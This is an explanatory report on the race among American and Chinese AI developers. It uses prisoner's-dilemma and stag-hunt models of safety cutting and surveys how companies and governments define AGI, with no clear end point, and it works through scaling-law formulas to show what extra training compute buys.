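# Competition among AI developers and the undefined end point of scaling

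## Background: who is competing, what scaling is, and why rivals may go faster than they want

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial-intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The largest of these companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing power to train and run their models. They are in a race, in the sense that each gains from being ahead and so has reason to go faster than it otherwise would. The race has no agreed finish, unlike a patent race, which ends when somebody gets the patent. AI developers speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. They do not agree on which capability would end the race (its end point) or on what the leader would gain by getting there (the prize).

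Whether the race has an end point matters because a developer in a hurry can save time by cutting safety investment, meaning the staff, months and computing power used to make models controllable and to test them. An end point would at least make the hurry temporary. Without one, the pressure may never ease, or competitors may have less reason to hurry than they think.

### The companies and the two countries

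Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three companies at the American frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) train their own models too. The lead among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can change within weeks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, combines many tests into one capability score. In late October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166 points. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 against Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top score has lately risen by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress.

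The other contest is between the United States and China. China has dozens of developers, and they compete as hard with one another as with the Americans. Besides DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, Gul lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan joined them with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones vary by source and date. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, and the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) overstated what the model had achieved. Kimi beat Claude Opus 4.8 in a widely watched ranking, but Opus 4.8 had already lost its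 place as Anthropic's flagship in June. In September, Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap "narrow and fragile", which seems about right. In November, Dan Wang still put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

The American advantage in chips is much larger. Wang estimates it at roughly seven to one. Bogaart and colleagues similarly find that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

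An American firm that considers slowing down has to account for both sets of rivals. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that today's gap between American and Chinese models may matter less than how large the gap would be if American firms slowed down. Chinese capability comes partly from domestic chips, talent and data, and partly from American sources such as smuggled chips and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The more it depends on American models, the less ground American firms would lose by slowing down, because Chinese firms would have less to copy.

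### What a training run is and what compute buys

A model consists of a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and a training run sets them. In the long first stage, called pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training then refines the result, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes computing power. It has taken more since developers found that models do better on hard problems when they generate long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

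Scaling means raising capability mainly by using more compute, more data and larger models, in training or when the model answers. Compute is the computing work this takes, or the chips that do it. Researchers have fitted formulas to the relationship between scale and capability, but the rough pattern that more compute has so far produced better models is enough to explain the spending.

Most of the compute used to develop a new model goes into finding out how to build it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Two far smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, used about 23% and 12% of their R&D compute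 spending on final runs. A company that learns from the leader which ideas work could in principle skip much of the experimentation, though three companies are too few to show how much.

Each step up in scale costs more than the last because training compute grows faster than chips improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the chip performance a dollar buys has grown only about 1.49-fold a year. At those rates, training costs should grow about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold growth that Epoch AI reports. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI has historically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of its GPT models, with GPT-5 as the exception. At the general trend, a hundredfold increase takes a little under three years, and the cost of a training run rises about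 36-fold over that period.

Developers have also been lengthening their training runs, but that source of growth is nearly exhausted. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. After that, developers must use more chips at once to keep up the old pace.

The companies' budgets have risen accordingly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had the equivalent of 1.6 million on the same date and Anthropic 1.2 million, with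 wide margins of error.

Customers and investors supply this money, and they can take it to whoever is ahead. A developer that slows down alone therefore risks losing both its position and the money for its next run. The heads of the leading American companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published afterward, the former Treasury official Connor Martin noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. However sincere the executives are, the stock market puts pressure on them not to slow down. Martin wrote that the companies see their situation as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma".

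### Two developers, two choices

The prisoner's dilemma is a simple model from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In this example, two developers, A and B, each choose either to be careful, keeping up safety investment and accepting the delay, or to be fast, cutting that investment. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each developer, with A's value first. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for now.

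| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A is fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 5 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. So A does better by going fast whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This can happen even if neither is reckless or greedy. Talking it over does not help much, because a promise to be careful doesn't change the payoffs, and each side still gains by breaking it.

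Now suppose that both come to value a lead less if they got it by cutting safety. Perhaps they think that a disaster with either company's model would ruin both, or that customers would desert a careless winner. Swap the 5 and the 3:

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A is fast** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together but can each catch only a hare alone. If B is careful, A now does best by being careful too. But if A expects B to go fast, A still does better by going fast, which yields 1 instead of 0. Mutual caution and mutual haste are both stable, since neither side gains by switching alone, and which one occurs depends on whether A and B trust each other to be careful.

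A's trust in B can be expressed as *p*, the probability A assigns to B being careful. On average, being careful is then worth 5*p* to A, and going fast is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Being careful is therefore better for A when *p* is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*p* for being careful and 1 + 4*p* for going fast, so going fast is better for A however much it trusts B.

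### How a race to the bottom arises

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three worked at OpenAI. They start with a company that is certain to be first, which would invest in safety as far as customers, courts and regulators gave it reason to. If the company has rivals and first place is worth more than second, any company that moves money and staff from safety to speed improves its expected position and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut safety too, to win their places back. Once all have cut, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but their systems are riskier. In the extreme case, they keep cutting until winning is worth almost nothing to the winner.

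Askell and colleagues state the assumptions behind the argument. Safety work must contribute less to speed than other things a company could buy. Being first must bring at least a moderate advantage, which it often doesn't. In many markets late entrants do better because they copy the pioneer's research and avoid its mistakes. Finally, no company can already have an entrenched lead, since a company far ahead has less need to trade safety for speed. This last assumption plainly holds at the American frontier in late 2026, where the top models are a few points apart.

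Drug companies also hurry to market, but Askell and colleagues think that regulation, liability and wary buyers have raised minimum standards there to a level most people accept. Buyers of AI can hardly judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm from a failure would fall on people who never bought it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, add that a company cannot credibly promise to keep up its standards while nobody outside can enforce the promise. This is why much of the argument about slowing down concerns a common rule, a limit that binds every developer at once. In the first table, a penalty of 3 for going fast would turn the 5 into 2 and the 1 into −2, and each developer would then do better by being careful whatever the other did.

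Short of such a rule, Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation easier. Write *a* for the value of mutual caution, *b* for being careful alone, *c* for going fast alone and *d* for both going fast. Being careful pays when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

and each condition moves one letter: more trust (*p* rises), a larger shared gain from caution (*a* rises), less to lose by being careful alone (*b* rises), less to win by exploiting a careful rival (*c* falls), and a worse result when everybody hurries (*d* falls). The effects can be large. If being careful alone in the stag hunt meant ruin, say −4 where the table has 0, A would need to be more than 71% confident in B, up from 33%. Any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, while the reverse does not hold, so it matters a good deal which of the two games developers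 are in. They can also be wrong about it. A company that overrates the gain from going fast alone will act as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma when it is not.

Cooperation here covers only safety, so companies that all keep to a testing standard can still compete over everything else. Askell and colleagues do not object to competition itself. A price war, for example, also pushes companies into choices that leave them all worse off, but it benefits buyers.

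Modeling the competition as a single round makes the outlook too pessimistic. Real developers interact repeatedly, and one that cuts corners today can expect the others to retaliate later. This reduces the gain from cutting corners and can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. But if progress became so fast that one breakthrough decided the competition, developers would be closer to playing a single round, and the threat of retaliation would do little to deter them.

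### Four things that may be uncertain about the end point

So the numbers in the tables depend on where the race leads, and people can be unsure about that in four distinct ways.

It is unclear which capability would count as the end point of scaling. It might be AGI, under some definition, or recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the research needed to produce stronger AI. There may also be no end point. Askell and colleagues considered the case for a definite one speculative, and thought AI development might turn out to be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which companies would still have reason to hurry.

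Two developers can agree on the target but disagree about how long it will take to reach. One may expect it to take a year and the other twenty. The time left affects how many more rounds they will compete in, and therefore whether concern for reputation and fear of retaliation can keep them careful.

The prize might be lasting dominance over every competitor or a few months of better sales. Its size determines how much a developer gains by going fast when its rivals don't, and that gain distinguishes the two games.

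Finally, nobody knows at what level of capability serious danger begins. If it begins only beyond the end point, a developer can hope to win first and be careful afterwards. If it begins earlier, the winner may not survive to benefit, and the payoff of 5 for going fast alone overstates what a developer can expect to gain.

A developer may be confident about one of these and know little about the rest, and all four need not have the same effect. More doubt about the prize might ease the race, for example, while more doubt about the distance might intensify it. The following sections cover which of them matters for how fast developers go and how much they invest in safety.

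## What developers and governments say they are trying to build

Most targets published by AI developers and governments have no usable test, and hardly any would give a developer that reached them a reason to stop. A patent race ends when a patent office applies a known test, names a winner and gives that winner exclusive rights. An AI race could end the same way if the competitors' targets had those features. For each target, one can ask whether it comes with a test, who decides that somebody has passed, whether it is a threshold or an open-ended direction, and what changes afterwards.

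### OpenAI's AGI and its automated researcher

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages, and a system that drafts contracts well but cannot lay bricks might meet the definition on one of these measures and fail on another. It is also unclear whether an AI outperforms an accountant if it makes fewer errors but costs more. In 2024, OpenAI's *About* page instead described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A model could fit that description without being autonomous, for instance if it beat experts in every exam but needed somebody to supervise each job.

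OpenAI also worried in the Charter that the last stage before AGI could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This is sensible because nobody has to prove that AGI exists before the race stops. But OpenAI judges both the odds and the rival's values, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Anthropic's chief executive now expects AI of roughly this kind within a year or two if current trends hold, and OpenAI is still competing with Anthropic.

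In July 2024 OpenAI adopted a five-step scale for measuring its progress, running from chatbots through reasoners, agents and innovators to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI fell on the scale, since none of the steps had that name.

OpenAI's later target is easier to check than general intelligence because it specifies jobs and dates. In October 2025 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI has since announced that it reached the intern stage, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, though it was again judging its own progress. An automated researcher is also an odd end point for a race, since its purpose is to produce stronger AI.

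Within about a week of that announcement, OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were publicly invoking the arrival of AGI. The debate was about how fast to go next rather than whether the race was over, which suggests that AGI is not the end point. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI to pursue what people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered calls for restraint by saying that the United States could not pause because China would not.

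### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

From 2019 to April 2026, money in a deal between OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, depended on the definition of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording over that period. At the start, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, even though OpenAI stood to gain from the decision.

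In 2023 the companies agreed that AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to documents The Information reported on the following year. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold could be many years away. The threshold was checkable, but it was the wrong measure because profits depend on competition as well as capability. Strong competition might keep even a very capable system from ever earning $100 billion, and a weaker system could earn that much if it had a monopoly.

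The companies tried a third arrangement in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but gave no criteria for the panel to apply. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods on verification or in 2030, whichever came first. But it would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. So even under a contract that made AGI a formal event, the companies assumed that both would go on building and selling models after it.

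OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their terms again in April 2026. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and Microsoft would hold a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Microsoft described the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported outright that it was gone. Both companies were well advised and had strong reasons to define AGI, but after trying a board's judgement, a profit figure and a panel, they settled on calendar dates. They may have had other motives, since OpenAI also gained the right to sell through any cloud provider. Still, these agreements are the best available evidence that AGI works badly as an end point when a lot of money depends on it.

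### The other American developers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "Powerful AI" to AGI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it is likely to arrive if scaling keeps working for another year or two. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes it more fully as a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able to work on its own for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Unlike OpenAI's definition, this description includes the number of copies and their speed, which greatly affect what the owner could do with the model. However, it is more a forecast than a test. Amodei expects progress to continue beyond this point, with AI helping to build better AI, which could speed up economic growth still further. He also thinks the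 most powerful systems may one day need rules closer to those for nuclear materials than to those for aircraft.

In the 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single threshold with a series of levels. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the lowest level, "Emerging", as matching unskilled people in non-physical tasks. In the paper, a "Competent" system performs at least at the median of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To count as general, a system has to reach its level across a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills.

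Defining AGI by levels clears up some arguments, because two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may have different levels in mind. But the paper has no fixed list of tasks, so the percentiles cannot yet settle a dispute. Reaching the highest level also would not end a race between developers, because the levels measure models against people. A developer whose model beats every human can still lose customers, or a war, to a rival with a better model.

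Meta defines its goal more by who gets the technology than by how capable it is. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg proposed giving everyone a superintelligence to pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with companies that would direct it centrally towards automating work. He gave no test for when this goal would be met. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had more recently warned that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". That warning is hard to reconcile with giving everyone a superintelligence, unless Meta intends to stop well short of that level.

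Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to understand the true nature of the universe. That goal has no obvious point of completion, and no rival could show that it had got there first.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba

Chinese developers use the same vocabulary and disagree in much the same way. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. He thought it might take two, five or ten years, and said that his staff disagreed on the date. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI is only the beginning and that the ultimate goal is artificial superintelligence that improves itself. He described three stages, in which AI learns from people, then acts for them, and finally surpasses them. Wu's goal lies beyond the point at which OpenAI's Charter implies that competition could stop, which is when a project succeeds at building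 AGI.

| Developer | Stated target | Test | Who decides | Threshold or direction | What changes on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI, in the Charter | Better than people at most valuable work; no measure | OpenAI | Threshold | Unclear; OpenAI would help a careful rival that got close first |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | A job description and a date | OpenAI | Threshold | AI research goes faster |
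| OpenAI and Microsoft, October 2025 to April 2026 | AGI, in the contract | No public criteria | OpenAI, then a panel | Threshold | Microsoft loses exclusive rights and its revenue share |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | A description; no measure | Nobody in particular | Loose threshold | Rapid growth, lost jobs, perhaps stricter rules |
| Google DeepMind | Levels of AGI | Percentiles of skilled adults; no fixed tasks | Nobody in particular | Several thresholds | New risks to assess at each level |
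| Meta | Personal superintelligence | None | Nobody in particular | Direction | Everybody has a very capable assistant |
| xAI | Understanding the universe | None | Nobody in particular | Direction | Nothing specific |
| DeepSeek | AGI | None | Nobody in particular | Destination without a date | Nothing specific |
| Alibaba | Self-improving superintelligence | Three broad stages | Nobody in particular | Direction, with AGI near the start | AI surpasses people and keeps improving |

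### The United States wants to stay ahead

Since an order of January 2025, reproduced by CustomsMobile, American policy has been to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In July the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opened with President Trump's statement that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Maintaining dominance is a goal with no finishing point. Dominance also differs from AGI in that two rivals can't both have it, so a country could build every system it planned and still miss the target because its rival had built better ones.

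In a passage that Asia Times quotes, the Action Plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and that America must win this race as it won the space race. The comparison is strange because the Moon landing was a single public event that both sides recognised. The Action Plan contains more than 90 federal actions, and officials could complete all of them without knowing whether the United States had won.

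The U.S. government has kept using this language. *Launching the Genesis Mission*, a 2025 order on AI for science reproduced by Ballotpedia, describes America as in a race for "global technology dominance", and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) has the heading "American AI dominance". When Bessent ruled out a pause, he added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". That is the stag hunt in which a country that is careful alone is ruined. A government can believe it is in this situation without having any particular capability in mind.

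On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed a White House accord on safety, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence", Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so the new term applies even to a program that recommends films. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress. In early December Giella found that federal agencies were still mixing the two terms, while California's governor had told state agencies to keep using "AI".

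The federal government now uses "superintelligence" for all AI. This is mostly branding, but anyone drafting a law or treaty on superintelligence needs the word to mean AI far beyond human ability. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would keep "SI" for frontier language models at or near that level.

The American government set up one real test in a June 2026 order on access to new models. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury would develop a secret benchmark that the NSA would use to decide whether a model counted as a frontier model. Companies can ask in advance whether a model is likely to qualify, but they can't check for themselves. Passing means only that a model is advanced enough for the government to want early access.

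### China's plans have dates and numbers

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in 2017, with stages ending in 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2030 it wanted Chinese AI to reach a world-leading level in theory, technology and applications, China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, and the core AI industry to exceed one trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion. In its *AI Plus* policy of August 2025, the State Council called for AI agents and new kinds of smart device to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for China to enter a new stage of "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

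Unlike dominance, China's targets for AI adoption and output are thresholds that officials can measure. China could meet the adoption targets with models no stronger than those it already has. This evidence suggests that the Chinese government is mainly competing to put AI to use. If so, the American picture of two countries racing towards one decisive capability is at least partly wrong.

This evidence is limited, partly because a government can have goals it does not publish. "World-leading" is a competitive aim, and only the goals for output and adoption are clearly measurable. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for China to seize the commanding heights of AI in industry, which also implies a rival. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, urged officials to take *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously, a phrase translated as either "artificial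 general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The first translation would put China in the same race as OpenAI, while the second describes a broadly useful technology.

| Government target | Test | Who decides | Threshold or direction | What changes on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: global AI dominance | None | Nobody in particular | A position to reach and then hold | Influence over standards; economic and military benefits |
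| US: "Super Intelligence" | The legal definition of AI | Federal agencies | Neither; existing AI qualifies | The wording of federal documents |
| US: frontier model | Secret benchmark | NSA | Threshold | The government gets early access, if the company takes part |
| China: world-leading AI by 2030 | Industry output; no measure of "leading" | Chinese authorities | Dated threshold | China becomes the main centre of AI innovation |
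| China: AI Plus | Adoption above 70%, then 90% | Chinese authorities | Dated thresholds | The next stage of the policy begins |

### Attempts to fix a definition, and the case for giving up

People have long defined AGI to suit different purposes. METR quotes a 1997 definition from work on international security, which required AI to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of paid work. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, started from psychology.

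"A Definition of AGI" defines the term as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten areas drawn from a long-standing theory of human mental abilities, such as general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, and storing new long-term memories. Each area is worth 10%, and AGI is 100%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, though both models are now well behind the frontier. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, while GPT-5 did very well in mathematics.

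This is an advance on the Charter because other people can apply the test and argue about particular scores. However, the equal weights are a choice, and a total can mislead. A model with full marks in nine areas and none in long-term memory would score 90%, yet it would forget everything it learned on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this. They also distinguish AGI from AI that can do all of AI research by itself, from superintelligence, and from AI that does nearly every job better and more cheaply than people. The first distinction matters for a race because a model could automate AI research while scoring well below 100%, so a developer that waited for AGI before becoming careful would have waited too long.

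*Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) describes several traps in making AGI the goal. A shared word creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. Vague claims are hard to refute, which makes for bad science. Researchers may pursue a goal because it is fashionable and well funded, whatever its merits, and an appeal to "generality" lets them put off deciding what a system is for. The goal also looks purely technical when it involves political choices, and many of the people it affects have no part in setting it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want to replace AGI with several specific goals and involve more people in choosing them. The illusion of consensus seems the most serious trap for the race among developers, because two companies that mean different things by AGI may each hurry to beat the other to a goal the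 other isn't pursuing.

A vague target can still be useful if it leads researchers to nearer goals that they can check. Liang chose mathematics and code as testing grounds for AGI partly because a program can verify the answers, and the research intern gave OpenAI a definite goal. Medicine does well enough without an agreed definition of health, and AI research has produced a great deal since John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 workshop proposal, long before anyone could say what would count as success.

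The reply works for research, where a nearer goal can be worth reaching even if the distant one turns out to be confused. It works much less well when something has to happen once the goal is reached. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that certain rights would end when AGI was achieved, so they needed a definition precise enough to identify the day.

### Which disagreements are only about words

Two people disagree only about words if they would agree on what to do next once they had a full description of the system. Trump's order and California's refusal clearly disagree only about words, since neither changes any system. The difference between OpenAI's "AGI" and Amodei's "Powerful AI" is probably close to being only about words, because people at both companies would recognise a model that works by itself and beats experts at most mental tasks, whatever they called it.

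The goals of Alibaba and OpenAI's Charter are further apart. Wu could accept the Charter's definition in full and still want to go on to self-improving superintelligence. The American government could accept it too and still want to be ahead of China afterwards. Agreeing on a definition would not settle these disagreements, because they are about what the goal should be. If every developer adopted the ten-part score, they would know who was closest to 100%, but most have given no reason to stop there.

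A definition can still be useful without marking an end point. Amodei proposes mandatory outside testing for every model above a set amount of compute, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. The government could block a model that failed. Inspectors could apply this rule without knowing whether the model was AGI.

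## What scaling laws predict and what they leave open

A developer can estimate the results of its next training run even if it does not know where the race ends. It uses a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to past training runs and extend to larger ones. The formula forecasts the training loss, a model's average error in predicting text, but not which abilities will appear as that error shrinks.

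In pre-training, a model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error on each token is the natural logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives an error of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss is the average of these errors. Some researchers prefer perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

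### Two formulas for the return on a larger run

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (weights). Loss fell along a power law as they increased model size, data or compute, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, each doubling cuts the loss by the same percentage, which for parameters was about 5% when data and compute were not the bottleneck. They advised using most of any additional compute for a larger model and comparatively little for extra data.

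Developers followed this advice until Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They fitted their estimates to more than 400 models and predicted that a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, trained with the same compute on over four times as much text, would perform better. They then trained such a model, Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. A developer could therefore gain on its competitors without buying more chips if it had a better way to divide compute between model size and data.

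Their formula for the loss *L* is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra error from having a model of limited size, and the third comes from limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

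These constants were somewhat off. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the formula. They got *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had added to the error. The old constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The new ones imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this ratio barely changes with scale because *a* and *b* are nearly equal.

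### What ten times the compute buys

Take Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula gives

*L* = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations. To use ten times as much and split the increase evenly, multiply both *N* and *D* by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The model now has 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens, and

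*L* = 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.921

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.023 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by less than 3% and takes perplexity from 7.2 to 6.8. The original constants give a slightly larger fall in loss, from 1.94 to 1.86. Each further tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining loss above *E*, so each one costs more than the last and lowers the loss by less.

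A developer in 2026 would not use these exact numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local fits whose slopes can differ between settings, so each developer has to fit its own. Developers also don't always want the lowest loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they train small models on more text than the formula recommends because small models are cheaper to run.

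### No mark on the curve

The formula does not identify a point at which a model becomes AGI or dangerous. Loss falls smoothly as *N* and *D* increase. *E* is the limit on predicting text, and a model would need infinite size and infinite data to reach it.

Kaplan and colleagues identified a possible end point for scaling. Their equations contradicted each other at about 10,000 petaflop-days of compute (a petaflop-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). They conjectured that language models of this kind might reach their maximum performance there, though they thought the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Chinchilla used about 6,800 petaflop-days, and frontier developers have since gone far beyond that. The apparent end point was probably a product of one way of training, because the contradiction arose from how slowly Kaplan's recipe added data, and Hoffmann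 and colleagues had replaced that recipe.

To predict a model's abilities from its loss, a developer needs a second relationship, which is much less well understood. The loss is an average, so a fall of 0.053 could come about in very different ways. The model might rate every correct token about 5% more likely than before, which hardly anyone would notice. Or it might improve on only one token in a hundred and rate that one nearly 200 times more likely, going from half a percent to near certainty. If those tokens were the hard steps in mathematical proofs, the model would have a new ability. Kaplan and colleagues made the same point by comparing the loss to an economy, whose smooth growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

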